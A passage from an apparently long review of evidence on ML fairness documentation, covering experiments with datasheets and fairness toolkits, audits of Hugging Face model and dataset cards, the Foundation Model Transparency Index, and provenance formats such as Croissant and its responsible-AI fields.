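The difference between 64% and 33% could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have raised an issue in either group, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group 15% of the time. Fisher's exact test also counts splits in the other direction that are at least as unlikely, which brings the probability to 22% (p ≈ 0.22). Researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

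The results are consistent with a datasheet making people anywhere from 9 percentage points less likely to 59 points more likely to speak up. Boyd would have needed more than 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points. Leaving out the participant who ignored the datasheet barely changes the result (p ≈ 0.20), and it would spoil the comparison, since people who skip a datasheet may also be less interested in ethics.

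The gap is smaller still for fairness. Participants could raise several issues, including privacy and the consequences of a false match. Five people with a datasheet and four without brought up biased training data while they worked. (Boyd's text and her breakdown by issue give slightly different totals, so these counts may be off by one or two.)

The datasheet was also more candid than most. Boyd wrote it herself, mixing facts about a real dataset with invented ones. She warned that the data might not represent the population in skin colour, age and gender, and recommended testing the software on women, older adults and people with dark skin. When Heger and colleagues had practitioners fill in datasheets for their own data, hardly anyone included such a warning. Boyd's experiment therefore tests how readers use a good datasheet, but provides little evidence about the sparse ones that practitioners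 tend to write.

Of the seven participants who spoke up unprompted, four first did so while reading the datasheet, two about privacy and two about bias. One of the two who raised bias was reacting to the datasheet's reassuring answer that someone had checked the sample for "basic demographic representativeness", rather than to the warning. This participant wondered how it had been checked, since image software often has trouble with skin tones.

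The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, so participants may have been quicker to think about race and policing than they would have been a year earlier. Both groups had seen the same news, so the timing does not favour either. Boyd also classified the remarks herself, and she could see from the screen recordings who had a datasheet.

She published the study in 2021 as *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. A study of 23 people can't fully support the claim in that title, but the result is encouraging enough to justify a larger trial.

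By the end of the interviews, all 12 participants without a datasheet had named an issue, five of them only when Boyd asked outright. Asking engineers about ethics may be an easier remedy than datasheets, and Boyd suggests it could help a great deal, which is encouraging for checklists. She also expects that engineers asked at every meeting would eventually answer "no" out of habit, so she proposes asking at irregular intervals.

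### From noticing to deciding

Most participants with a datasheet kept it on screen while they thought through an issue. One was skipping through it, dismissing questions as irrelevant, until they read that nobody had analysed the data's impact on the people in it. The participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable", and began to think beyond the immediate task. Disclosing that an analysis wasn't done can evidently be useful to a reader.

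Towards the end of each session, Boyd described the skew to everyone, including those who had missed it, and asked what they would do. Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Taken alone, that split would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.04), and it matters more than the main result because it concerns a decision. But Boyd recorded many kinds of proposal and had not singled this one out in advance, and among so many, one or two would probably divide unevenly by chance.

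Some of the other ideas were poor. Two participants thought of darkening photographs of light-skinned people. One of them, who had a datasheet, dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too. The other looked up methods and planned to automate the process. Another participant with a datasheet suggested deleting the images the software did badly on, which would raise its score by excluding the people it worked badly for.

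Participants also disagreed about what mix of people to aim for. Some wanted equal numbers from every group, others wanted to match the chain's customers or the US population, and one wanted to match the criminal population. Only two, both of whom had a datasheet, wanted whatever mix would make the software about equally accurate for each group. No participant had to carry out a plan, pay for photographs or persuade the client.

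### A reminder, a white paper and better data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger experiment that evaluated the finished software. It tested two forms of written advice, not datasheets or checklists. About 400 engineers each built a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information in a job application. Most were students at a machine-learning bootcamp doing graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers ran every program on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew, and on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

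They assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Training data | Written advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None | The baseline |
| Sample without the skew | None | Less biased predictions |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly for reasons other than reduced bias |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a plain-language white paper on correcting for skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it |

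The third result involves two ways a program can be wrong about a group. It may consistently score women too low, which is bias, or it may score them too high about as often as too low, which is variance. The reminder mostly reduced variance, so engineers who saw it seem to have built better programs in general without correcting the particular fault it described.

Engineers who were given the white paper but did not follow its advice wrote worse programs than those who were given only the reminder. A longer document can therefore be less useful than a short one, even when its advice is sound, if most readers can't or won't apply it.

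Better data helped most, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers changing their behaviour. Engineers with better data worked longer hours and responded more strongly to incentives, presumably because they got more done in each extra hour.

Cowgill and colleagues support the idea behind datasheets, that skewed data causes biased predictions and that fixing the data works. They also show that telling engineers about a problem is a weak substitute for fixing it. But the engineers who got advice had to correct the skew in their code, using the sample they had been given. On a real team, someone who learns of a gap from a datasheet may be able to collect more data, as the Microsoft checklist recommends. The advice was also general, whereas a datasheet can specify which group is missing from a particular dataset. Predicting test scores for homework also differs from shipping a product,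 and Cowgill and colleagues caution that their results may be specific to the setting.

### What fairness toolkits add

Researchers have also watched practitioners use fairness toolkits. These are software libraries that calculate measures such as the difference in error rates between groups, or adjust a model to reduce that difference. The two best known are Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

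Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, gave practitioners records of about 650 Portuguese secondary-school pupils and asked them to predict who would need tutoring. The eleven people who completed the study had all encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. They built a model, explored two fairness toolkits and then tried to use one of them while thinking aloud. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how people use toolkits but not whether they would have done better without them.

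Of the nine participants who identified sex as a sensitive attribute, seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. This often fails because other attributes act as proxies for the missing ones. None of the seven considered this possibility.

The toolkits also influenced how participants defined the problem. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category once they saw that the toolkits handled categories better. A grade contains more information than a label like "needs help", so the switch could affect who gets a tutor, yet only two participants in the whole study objected to letting a tool determine the question. When writing code, most participants copied the toolkit's examples, and only one tried to work out what the chosen measure would mean for the pupils.

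Time pressure explains some of this. In a survey that accompanied the study, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work.

*☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring an effect. The researchers interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 20 already knew one of the same two toolkits. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness methods, planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, took a tutorial on one toolkit, and then planned a similar model to predict the use of medical services.

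Before the tutorial, the ten participants did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed how their model's results might be unfair, compared fairness measures and considered remedies. The toolkits had no visible effect on whether participants considered wider harms, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all.

Some of the improvement probably came from the interview itself, which lasted about two hours and included many questions about harm. One participant credited "this discussion altogether" more than the toolkit. A comparison group that had the discussion without the tutorial would have helped separate the effect of the interview from that of the tutorial.

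Many participants used the toolkits uncritically. They calculated every available measure without considering what each one meant, or declared a model acceptable once some arbitrary figure looked good. This group included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the 11 most experienced. Experience may teach caution, but people who were already cautious may also be more likely to stay in the field. The practitioners who matched their measures to the use case had often learned about fairness in conversation with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines.

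Some of these lessons should carry over to documents. People under time pressure copy the nearest example, whether it is a toolkit's sample code or another team's finished data card. They also tend to look only for the harms that the tool covers, so a form that omits a harm may make people less likely to think of it. Much of the benefit also seems to come from conversation, as it did for the team in the checklist interviews that used Deon.

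Other findings about toolkits do not transfer to documentation. A toolkit measures a gap between groups, while a datasheet can at most help someone suspect one. Balayn and colleagues saw no change on the question of whether to build the system, which is unsurprising because neither toolkit is designed to raise it. Microsoft's checklist begins with that question, so the toolkit result is not evidence that a checklist would fail in the same way.

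### Model cards and downloads

One intervention took place outside the laboratory. For *What's documented in AI?*, a large survey of documentation on Hugging Face, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) wrote model cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes on each card, and the cards averaged almost 600 words. The team published 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, it randomly selected 92 models of similar age and popularity that also lacked a proper card.

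The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because downloads across the whole site rise and fall. They therefore used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Here Y is a model's weekly downloads, divided by its own average from before the cards went up so that a few very popular models do not dominate. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others. P is 1 after the cards went up and 0 before. Downloads change by β₂ in the comparison group and by β₂ + β₃ in the treated group, so β₃ is the difference that the cards may explain. This interpretation holds only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the cards.

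| Batch | Models given a card | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The estimated effect in the first batch is −0.2 percentage points (2.2 − 2.4), with a margin of roughly 4 points either way. The second batch shows a large increase, and the difference between its two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.01).

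Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were choosing models. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The first batch was also larger and gave the more precise estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small, and they want larger randomised studies. Until then, the sensible reading is that a good model card might increase downloads by an unknown amount.

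Even a firm result on downloads would not show whether the cards improve fairness. Some people may have downloaded a model because the card explained how to run it. A card that warns that a model works badly for some group might succeed by reducing downloads, or by leaving the number unchanged but attracting people with more suitable projects. More downloads could even do harm if the model is biased and its new users skip the section on limitations. The experiment also could not detect whether developers benefit from reflecting on their own models, because somebody else wrote the cards.

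### Newer studies and the missing trial

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly dealt with related questions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) is about people who make parole decisions with the help of AI, not the engineers who build the system. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) relates how closely model cards follow a draft template to how much people reuse the models, but reuse, like downloads, measures popularity.

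*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) examines how people understand a tool that scores systems for fairness. Three of the five participants looked at the overall score first and checked the specific measures only if it was low. Five people are too few to generalise from, but anyone who does this could have missed the failures that *Gender Shades* found.

None of these experiments gives a datasheet or checklist to some product teams but not others and then measures how their products treat different groups. Such a trial would have to randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share documents. One set of teams would use the checklist or datasheet, and another would work as usual. A third could hold a fairness meeting of the same length without a document, to test whether the conversation alone is enough. Outside testers would then measure each product's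 error rates by group before launch and again some months later, using data the teams had not chosen.

The main obstacle is the number of teams the trial would need. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups averages 8 percentage points across products, with a standard deviation of 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in the average gap from 8 points to 6, the trial would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² ÷ 2² ≈ 141 teams in each arm. If it also measured every product's gap at the start, and the early and late gaps had a correlation of 0.7, about 72 teams per arm would be enough. Few companies have that many comparable teams, so several would have to take part, and each would have to let outsiders measure flaws in its products that it might prefer not to know about.

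A company that already plans to introduce datasheets everywhere could run such an experiment more easily by introducing them to teams in random order. Teams still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and every team would eventually get datasheets.

A cheaper first step would be to repeat the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues with a datasheet in place of the white paper. Several hundred engineers would get the same skewed data and a small budget for buying more examples, and half of them would also get a datasheet that identified the missing group. The experiment would show whether the datasheet led engineers to spend the money on examples from that group and whether it made their programs fairer. It would not show whether a manager facing a launch deadline would approve the purchase, which would need a separate study.

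## Audits of published dataset documentation

Audits of published documentation don't need volunteers, so they can cover far more documents than experiments or interviews can. Most audits of dataset cards and model cards use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish datasets and models. The site suggests a standard layout for cards and lets researchers download them in bulk.

### How an audit works, and what title matching misses

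In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) audited every dataset on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. They downloaded each dataset's README, the text file that serves as its card. They used a program to find headings that exactly matched the titles Hugging Face suggests, check whether there was any text under them and count the words. Five doctoral students also rated a random sample of 150 cards from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, such as how well the card described the data.

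The suggested layout has five sections. The one most relevant to fairness is "Considerations for Using the Data", which has subsections on social impact, biases and other limitations.

Title matching is fast, and 84% of the section titles on these cards matched a suggested one. But it only detects whether a heading has text under it. Suppose the company in the mole example published its images and reported the 4% with dark skin in a table under "Dataset Structure". The program would find nothing under "Considerations". If the company instead wrote "none known" under "Discussion of Biases", the program would count that subsection as complete.

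Audits in which people read the cards have found both empty sections and information in unexpected places. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, read random samples of 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards from July 2022. About 52% of the model cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all the cards had that heading with nothing under it. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people checked 500 model cards against the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template. They sometimes found information outside its expected section, such as dataset details in a model's general description.

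Section titles vary much more on model cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section titles on 100 cards, including 97 for usage information. A program that looked for only one of those 97 titles would miss usage information listed under the others.

Hand rating avoids these errors only if the raters look for the right things. Yang and colleagues' students rated seven qualities, none of them about bias or fairness. They gave their highest average score, 2.92 out of 5, to descriptions of the data and their lowest, 1.14, to guidance on using it. Neither method checks whether a card is accurate.

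### Dataset cards in March 2023

| Datasets on Hugging Face | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,065 | 100% |
| With a card file | 14,011 | 58.2% |
| With a card that was not empty | 7,433 | 30.9% |

Almost half of the card files were empty, so an audit that only counted files would have nearly doubled the apparent rate of documentation.

Only 30.9% of datasets had a non-empty card, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. Just 82 datasets made up 80% of downloads.

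Popular datasets had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% of the cards had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Yet the section on social impact, bias and limitations took up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards, while description and structure took up 36.2% and 33.6%.

Many of the top 100 cards probably have only a line or a placeholder under the considerations heading. The section was counted as filled in for 86.0% of these cards but made up only 2.1% of their text. Across all the cards that had the section, it averaged 98 words. If the 86 sections were that long, the top 100 cards would have to average about 4,000 words for the sections to make up only 2.1% of the text. The average for all 7,433 cards was 234 words. The 86.0% is therefore weak evidence that the cards' creators discussed bias.

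Across all cards, popular or not, 8% had any text in the considerations section, compared with 46% for the description and 34% for the structure. (Yang and colleagues also write that only about 2% of cards contain the section, but that number seems to be its share of the text.) On GitHub, which has no standard layout for dataset documentation, 2% had a considerations section with any text. The headings suggested for cards may have encouraged some people to write about limitations, but the difference could also arise because the two sites host different datasets.

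Some of the completed sections contain information that a dataset user would need. One speech dataset's card included a warning that women were fewer than half of the speakers in most of the dataset's languages. Other cards described biases from the choice of search terms or from annotators' subjective judgements. Hugging Face's user study found that the limitations section was the hardest to write, which fits what practitioners told Heger and colleagues about the corresponding datasheet questions.

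Companies followed the suggested layout most closely and individual academics least. Universities and research labs wrote the longest cards, at 427 words on average.

### Why popularity is not evidence that cards work

A good dataset card may attract users. Heavy use may also improve the card, because users ask questions and give somebody a reason to write down the answers. Both may also depend on who publishes the dataset, since a famous laboratory has staff to write documentation and a name that attracts downloads, unlike a student uploading a test file.

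Yang and colleagues ranked datasets only against others from the same month and field, and the higher-ranked datasets still had longer cards. This makes it less likely that age or subject explains the link between rank and card length, but it does not rule out reputation or money.

Yang and colleagues also trained a language model to predict a dataset's download ranking from the text of its card. When they deleted the usage instructions from 567 cards and ran the model again, the average predicted score dropped from 0.392 to 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows only that the model had learned to associate usage instructions with popular datasets. The paper describes the drop as a 1.85% decrease in downloads, but the experiment did not measure any change in actual downloads.

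For model cards, the link between documentation and downloads is weak and disappears among the most popular models. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared the wording of model cards with a draft documentation standard. Closeness to the draft had a correlation of 0.33 with downloads among 92 cards for models with moderate numbers of downloads, and −0.04 among 39 of the most popular models. Experiments like Liang and colleagues' trial with 42 models could provide better evidence, though that trial was inconclusive.

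### Model cards and the sections that software wrote

The same article by Liang and colleagues includes an audit of model cards from October 2022. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect each section of a card.

| Section | All model cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
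| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 30.1% of the limitations sections, or about 5% of all the cards, discussed limitations of the data, such as bias or poor coverage. Evaluation sections tended to report one result for a whole test set. *Gender Shades* found failures that this kind of figure had hidden.

The environmental sections show that a count of sections can be misleading. Liang and colleagues found 639 of them, but 542 appear to have come from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. The text of these sections matched the tools' template exactly. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3% of all the cards, on which a person may have written the section.

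Liang and colleagues welcome the automatic sections because they make developers aware of their models' carbon emissions. An emissions figure is useful to readers even if a tool enters it, but an automatic figure is not evidence that the developer thought about emissions. Similarly, if a tool added a standard paragraph on bias to every card, the next audit would record a large improvement even if no developer had tested a model on different groups.

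Environmental and training sections were becoming more common in the cards at the time, while the other sections, including limitations, were becoming less common.

### A close reading of 25 datasets

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, examined a small sample in depth. They randomly selected 25 datasets published between 2021 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with its own rules on documentation. They assessed each dataset's documentation on 19 dimensions drawn partly from the work of archivists, including whether the creators had weighed benefits against harms and whether they had defined the population the data was supposed to represent. Each dimension had a minimum standard, which a dataset passed or failed, and a standard of excellence, which it could meet fully, partly or not at all.

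Six of the 25 datasets had no datasheet or similar document. The other 19 each had one, but all 19 documents had weaknesses. Some creators had modified a standard datasheet or checklist and left out important details. Others gave answers that were ambiguous or that nobody outside the project could verify. Title matching would have missed most of these faults, because it would count a vague answer as text and would find no empty section where a creator had deleted a question.

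The sample had only 25 datasets, so the share of all NeurIPS datasets that lack a document could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 43%. The finding that the documents had gaps is better supported, since every document had them.

Even careful readers can disagree about how to rate documentation. In the training round, 32% of the ratings were inconsistent. The researchers clarified the criteria after each round, and the figure fell to 7% by the last. They acknowledge they can't tell how much of the improvement came from clearer criteria and how much from practice.

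Some of the disagreements between raters were about what counts as good documentation. For one dataset, a rater gave no credit for ethics because the creators had written only a standard statement, while another gave partial credit because they had identified possible negative effects. A third saw no identifiable risk in the dataset and so thought it needed no further discussion. Raters also had trouble with words that mean different things in different fields. To an archivist, "reliable" data faithfully represents the facts it records, but one rater gave full marks for reliability because the dataset had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan.

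A published percentage for "bias documented" depends on how strict the raters were. Title matching gives more consistent results, but only because it doesn't assess the quality of the text.

### The training data behind commercial models

Audits of Hugging Face do not cover the data behind many of the most widely used AI systems, because the companies that build them do not publish it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores such companies on what they disclose about their main models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of them about training data.

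According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. As in both earlier editions, training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. They scored poorly both on how they acquired the data and on its basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed about five times as much as the rest about the resources they used to build their models, including data.

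The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in openness. The researchers replaced or tightened many of the indicators in 2025 and added new companies, some of which scored very low. Companies that prepare reports on their own practices also tend to score higher, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. But some of the decline was real. The university's AI institute notes in *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* that Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

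A company could satisfy all 20 data indicators without giving readers enough information to judge whether its data is fair. The indicators cover the data's sources, the pay of the people who produce it, how the company processes it and which subjects it includes. None covers how many people of each race, gender or age appear in it, the kind of information that exposed the problem in *Gender Shades*.

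### Has fairness content grown, or only the number of cards?

Bajcsy and Keyrouz crawled Hugging Face in December 2025 and found 2,305,649 models, about 67% of which had a README file. The share was 43% in October 2022, and the number of models with a card has grown nearly fiftyfold since then.

Cards have become longer too. The average was 191 words in October 2022 and 436 in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 1.25 million cards. A few very long files, including one of 2.8 million words, inflate the later average, but even the median of 238 words was higher than the 2022 average.

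Some of the extra text may come from templates that were never filled in. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in all 1.58 million README files they had downloaded, leaving out common ones such as "the". The four most frequent were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". Hugging Face's template marks unanswered fields with "More Information Needed" and labels some of them optional, so the most likely explanation is that many people published the template without completing it. "Limitations" is also among the top 20, perhaps for the same reason.

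Whether fairness content has kept pace is harder to establish, because each audit measured something different.

| Date | Documents | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 321 dataset cards, read by hand | Any content on social impact, bias or limitations | 9% |
| July 2022 | 378 model cards, read by hand | A section on ethical considerations | 0.3% |
| October 2022 | 32,111 model cards, searched by keyword | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
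| March 2023 | 7,433 dataset cards, matched by title | Any text in the section on social impact, bias and limitations | 8% |
| December 2025 | 100 model cards, rated for content | Any mention of bias or fairness | About 60% |

The two figures for dataset cards are the most comparable because both concern the same section of the same template. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the number of non-empty dataset cards almost quadrupled, from 1,925 to 7,433. The share with anything in that section stayed at 8% or 9%, so more cards discussed bias only because there were more cards overall.

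Mamirov and colleagues' sample was almost certainly better documented than most, so the 60% they found in December 2025 may not reflect a dramatic improvement. More than 90% of their 100 cards reported evaluation metrics, whereas in 2022 only 47% of even the most downloaded models had an evaluation section. They also gave credit for a passing mention, and found that many cards dealt with bias only superficially. Their proposed scoring system gives fairness testing three points out of 100.

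Other recent audits suggest that the old imbalance remains. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compares selected datasets from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI. Very few had even half of the information the researchers looked for, although those on Hugging Face had the most on average. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that dataset cards gave plenty of detail on structure and collection but little on privacy, ethics or limitations. Model cards were even less complete, with almost nothing on ethics or safety.

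*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) measured general completeness rather than fairness. Researchers automatically generated an inventory of what went into each of 97,940 models, using the information on its page. The inventories scored 54 out of 100 on average, and the information from model cards was among the weakest parts.

The number of cards that discuss fairness has very probably risen, but there is no good evidence that the share has. Researchers could settle the question fairly cheaply by rating random samples of older and current cards by the same criteria. They could draw the older samples from the collections published by Lang Oreamuno and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and the current one from today's site. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on how fully developers had documented 50 AI models, for less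 than $3. At that rate, each sample of 1,000 cards would cost about $60 to rate. People would still need to check some of the ratings, particularly for cards whose only text about bias came from a template.

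## Provenance records and audits of licences and sources

A dataset card can describe its data well but omit where the data came from, which provenance records should document. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 95 publications on the subject and distinguished provenance from traceability and transparency. Traceability is the ability to link a model's output to the data behind it, and transparency is how much of the model and its training outsiders can inspect.

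### What a record holds and where it breaks

A full provenance record covers the licence and the terms of consent, as well as sources, dates and changes. Licences and consent are easy to confuse. The copyright owner, usually the photographer or writer, grants the licence, but consent comes from the person the data is about, who may not own the copyright.

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Nairobi photographs a mole, posts the picture on a patients' forum and asks whether she should worry. Some years later, the picture is one of many thousands used to build a medical app.

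| Stage | What happens | What a full record would keep | What often gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | She posts the photograph | Her username, the date, her caption, the forum's terms | Nothing yet |
| Dataset | A university copies the forum's pictures and publishes them under an open licence | Each page's address and the date of copying | The forum's terms, and the fact that nobody asked her |
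| Derived dataset | Another team crops the pictures, merges them with two other collections and labels them with software | The name and version of each parent dataset, every processing step, the labelling software | The page addresses, and with them the only clue to her country |
| Model | A company trains a model on the derived dataset | The dataset's name and version | Any link between her photograph and what the model does |
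| Application | A start-up builds an app on the model | The model's name and version | Everything before the model |

People who use a dataset later can rarely recover provenance information that has been lost. Once the second team deletes the page addresses, nobody can ask the woman for permission, remove her picture if she objects, or count how many pictures came from Africa. The team may not notice the loss, because it needs only the images and labels.

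Even careful developers lose information when they train a model. Training turns the data into numerical weights, and Hohensinner and colleagues explain that these do not link back to the examples. Developers therefore need a written record to connect the model to its data.

### Writing provenance down in advance or inferring it afterwards

Without such a record, a developer can try to infer from a model's output which data shaped it. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on five datasets, including one of medical conversations, and compared several ways to identify the dataset behind each answer. Matching the words of an answer against the training data identified the right dataset 57% to 58% of the time. A small second model, trained to sort answers by dataset, was right about 98% of the time.

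The researchers' own system, DebugLM, relies on provenance that developers record beforehand. It adds a source tag to the training examples, and the model learns to report that tag whenever a developer puts a special marker before a question. The reported tag was correct about 96% of the time. DebugLM was slightly less accurate than the small second model on ordinary answers, but it held up better when the researchers restricted answers to a single letter, because the methods that identify the source afterwards had little text to work from. On one dataset, the accuracy of those methods fell to nearly 0%.

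Telling five quite different datasets apart is much easier than telling thousands apart. All these methods need access to the training data, so an outsider could not use them on a company that keeps its data secret. They also produce just the name of a dataset, which helps with fairness only if somebody recorded who is in that dataset.

Outsiders more often want to know whether a model trained on one particular record, such as the woman's photograph. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, cite research showing that tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm this or rule it out. They want developers to commit to their data in advance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a list of sources, licences and processing steps, which would reveal any later change to the list. Software then produces a mathematical proof that the training used the listed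 data, without revealing the data itself. Anyone can check the proof in under 0.2 seconds. Producing it takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 steps if the computer handles them one after another.

The same system can enforce quotas, so a company could prove that a promised share of its training examples came from African clinics. But the proof covers only the calculation, so it would still pass if somebody entered the wrong country in the original list.

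### Croissant and its responsible-AI fields

Most provenance records are much simpler than this. The most common format is Croissant, which is machine-readable and maintained by the MLCommons consortium. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every record to include the dataset's name, description, creator, licence, publication date, web address and files.

Provenance is recommended but not required. The latest version, 1.1, uses a web standard that links each dataset to its parent, to the activity that produced it (such as a web crawl) and to the person or program responsible. Creators can attach this information to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so the derived dataset could in principle include the Nairobi photograph's full history.

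A separate extension covers responsible AI. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the extension's designers compared existing formats, including Hugging Face's dataset cards and Google's Data Cards, and built on their existing questions. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines 20 fields. The following bear most directly on fairness.

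| Field | What the creator enters | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| annotatorDemographics | The backgrounds of the people who labelled the data | Whose judgement the labels reflect |
| annotationsPerItem | How many people labelled each item | Whether disagreement could have shown up at all |
| dataAnnotationAnalysis | Disagreements between annotators, including between social groups | Which labels one group would dispute |
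| machineAnnotationTools | Software that added labels | Whether the labels may repeat a program's mistakes |
| dataCollectionMissingData | What is missing | Whether the gaps fall on one group |
| personalSensitiveInformation | Sensitive attributes, such as gender, age or language | Whether a comparison between groups is possible |
| dataBiases | Known biases | Whom a model may serve badly |
| dataLimitations | Known limits and uses to avoid | Where not to use the data |
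| dataSocialImpact | Possible effects on society | Which harms the creator thought of |

One of the extension's examples is DICES, a dataset for testing chatbot safety. Its creators recruited raters from a balanced mix of backgrounds and treated their disagreements as information, whereas many projects would have treated them as errors and averaged them out.

None of the 20 fields is for the demographics of the people *in* the data. Such a field, dataCollectionDemographics, appears in the specification's discussion of inclusion but not in its list of fields. MLCommons acknowledges that inclusion was not a focus of this first version. The company in the mole example would have to report in free text, probably under dataBiases, that 4% of its images show dark skin. Nineteen of the 20 fields take free text, so automatic checks on those fields have the same weakness as title matching.

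Version 1.1 offers more detail about annotators. In one of its examples, each label on an image comes with the gender and age of the person who chose it. A reader might learn from the older field that half the annotators were women, but could use the new structure to check whether women and men labelled the same images differently. Creators would have to take care, since publishing an age and gender with every label could identify some annotators.

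Version 1.1 can also record consent, using codes from medical research for permitted uses such as "General Research Use". Software could then stop a company from using research-only data in a product, but only if the codes are entered correctly. In one of the specification's examples, the text describes permission for general research, while the code beneath it permits health and medical use. Software would follow the code, though a careful reader might notice the mismatch.

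### Who fills in the records

MLCommons (2026) announced in February that 700,000 datasets carried Croissant metadata. The Open Data Institute, which helped write Croissant 1.1, puts the number at over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. The figures are inconsistent, presumably because they come from different dates or ways of counting.

Nearly all of these records appear to be generated automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Get Croissant metadata*, the site generates a record for every dataset that it can convert to a standard table format. Slides from the Croissant team at NeurIPS list Kaggle as another platform that generates the metadata itself. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) reported that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML together described over 400,000 datasets in the format, and that this had taken "minimal effort" because the platforms already held most of the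 information. No one has published a breakdown of automatic and handwritten records, but if the Open Data Institute's figure is right, the automatic records on a single site outnumber MLCommons' total count.

Hugging Face's sample of an automatically generated record describes DuoRC, a set of questions and answers about film plots. It gives the dataset's name, creator, licence, keywords and columns, except for the column with the answers, which the software skipped. The file defines terms for biases, data collection and sensitive information but uses none of them. The description mentions that crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers, but no field covers who they were.

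A creator who wants to add more can write a separate Croissant file. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Generating Croissant Metadata for Custom Image Dataset*, this does not change the record the site generates, so people who rely on that record may never see the added information. MIT's *croissant-baker*, a program that creates Croissant files, similarly automates only part of the work. It infers the columns and data types from the files, but the creator has to type in any biases or annotator demographics.

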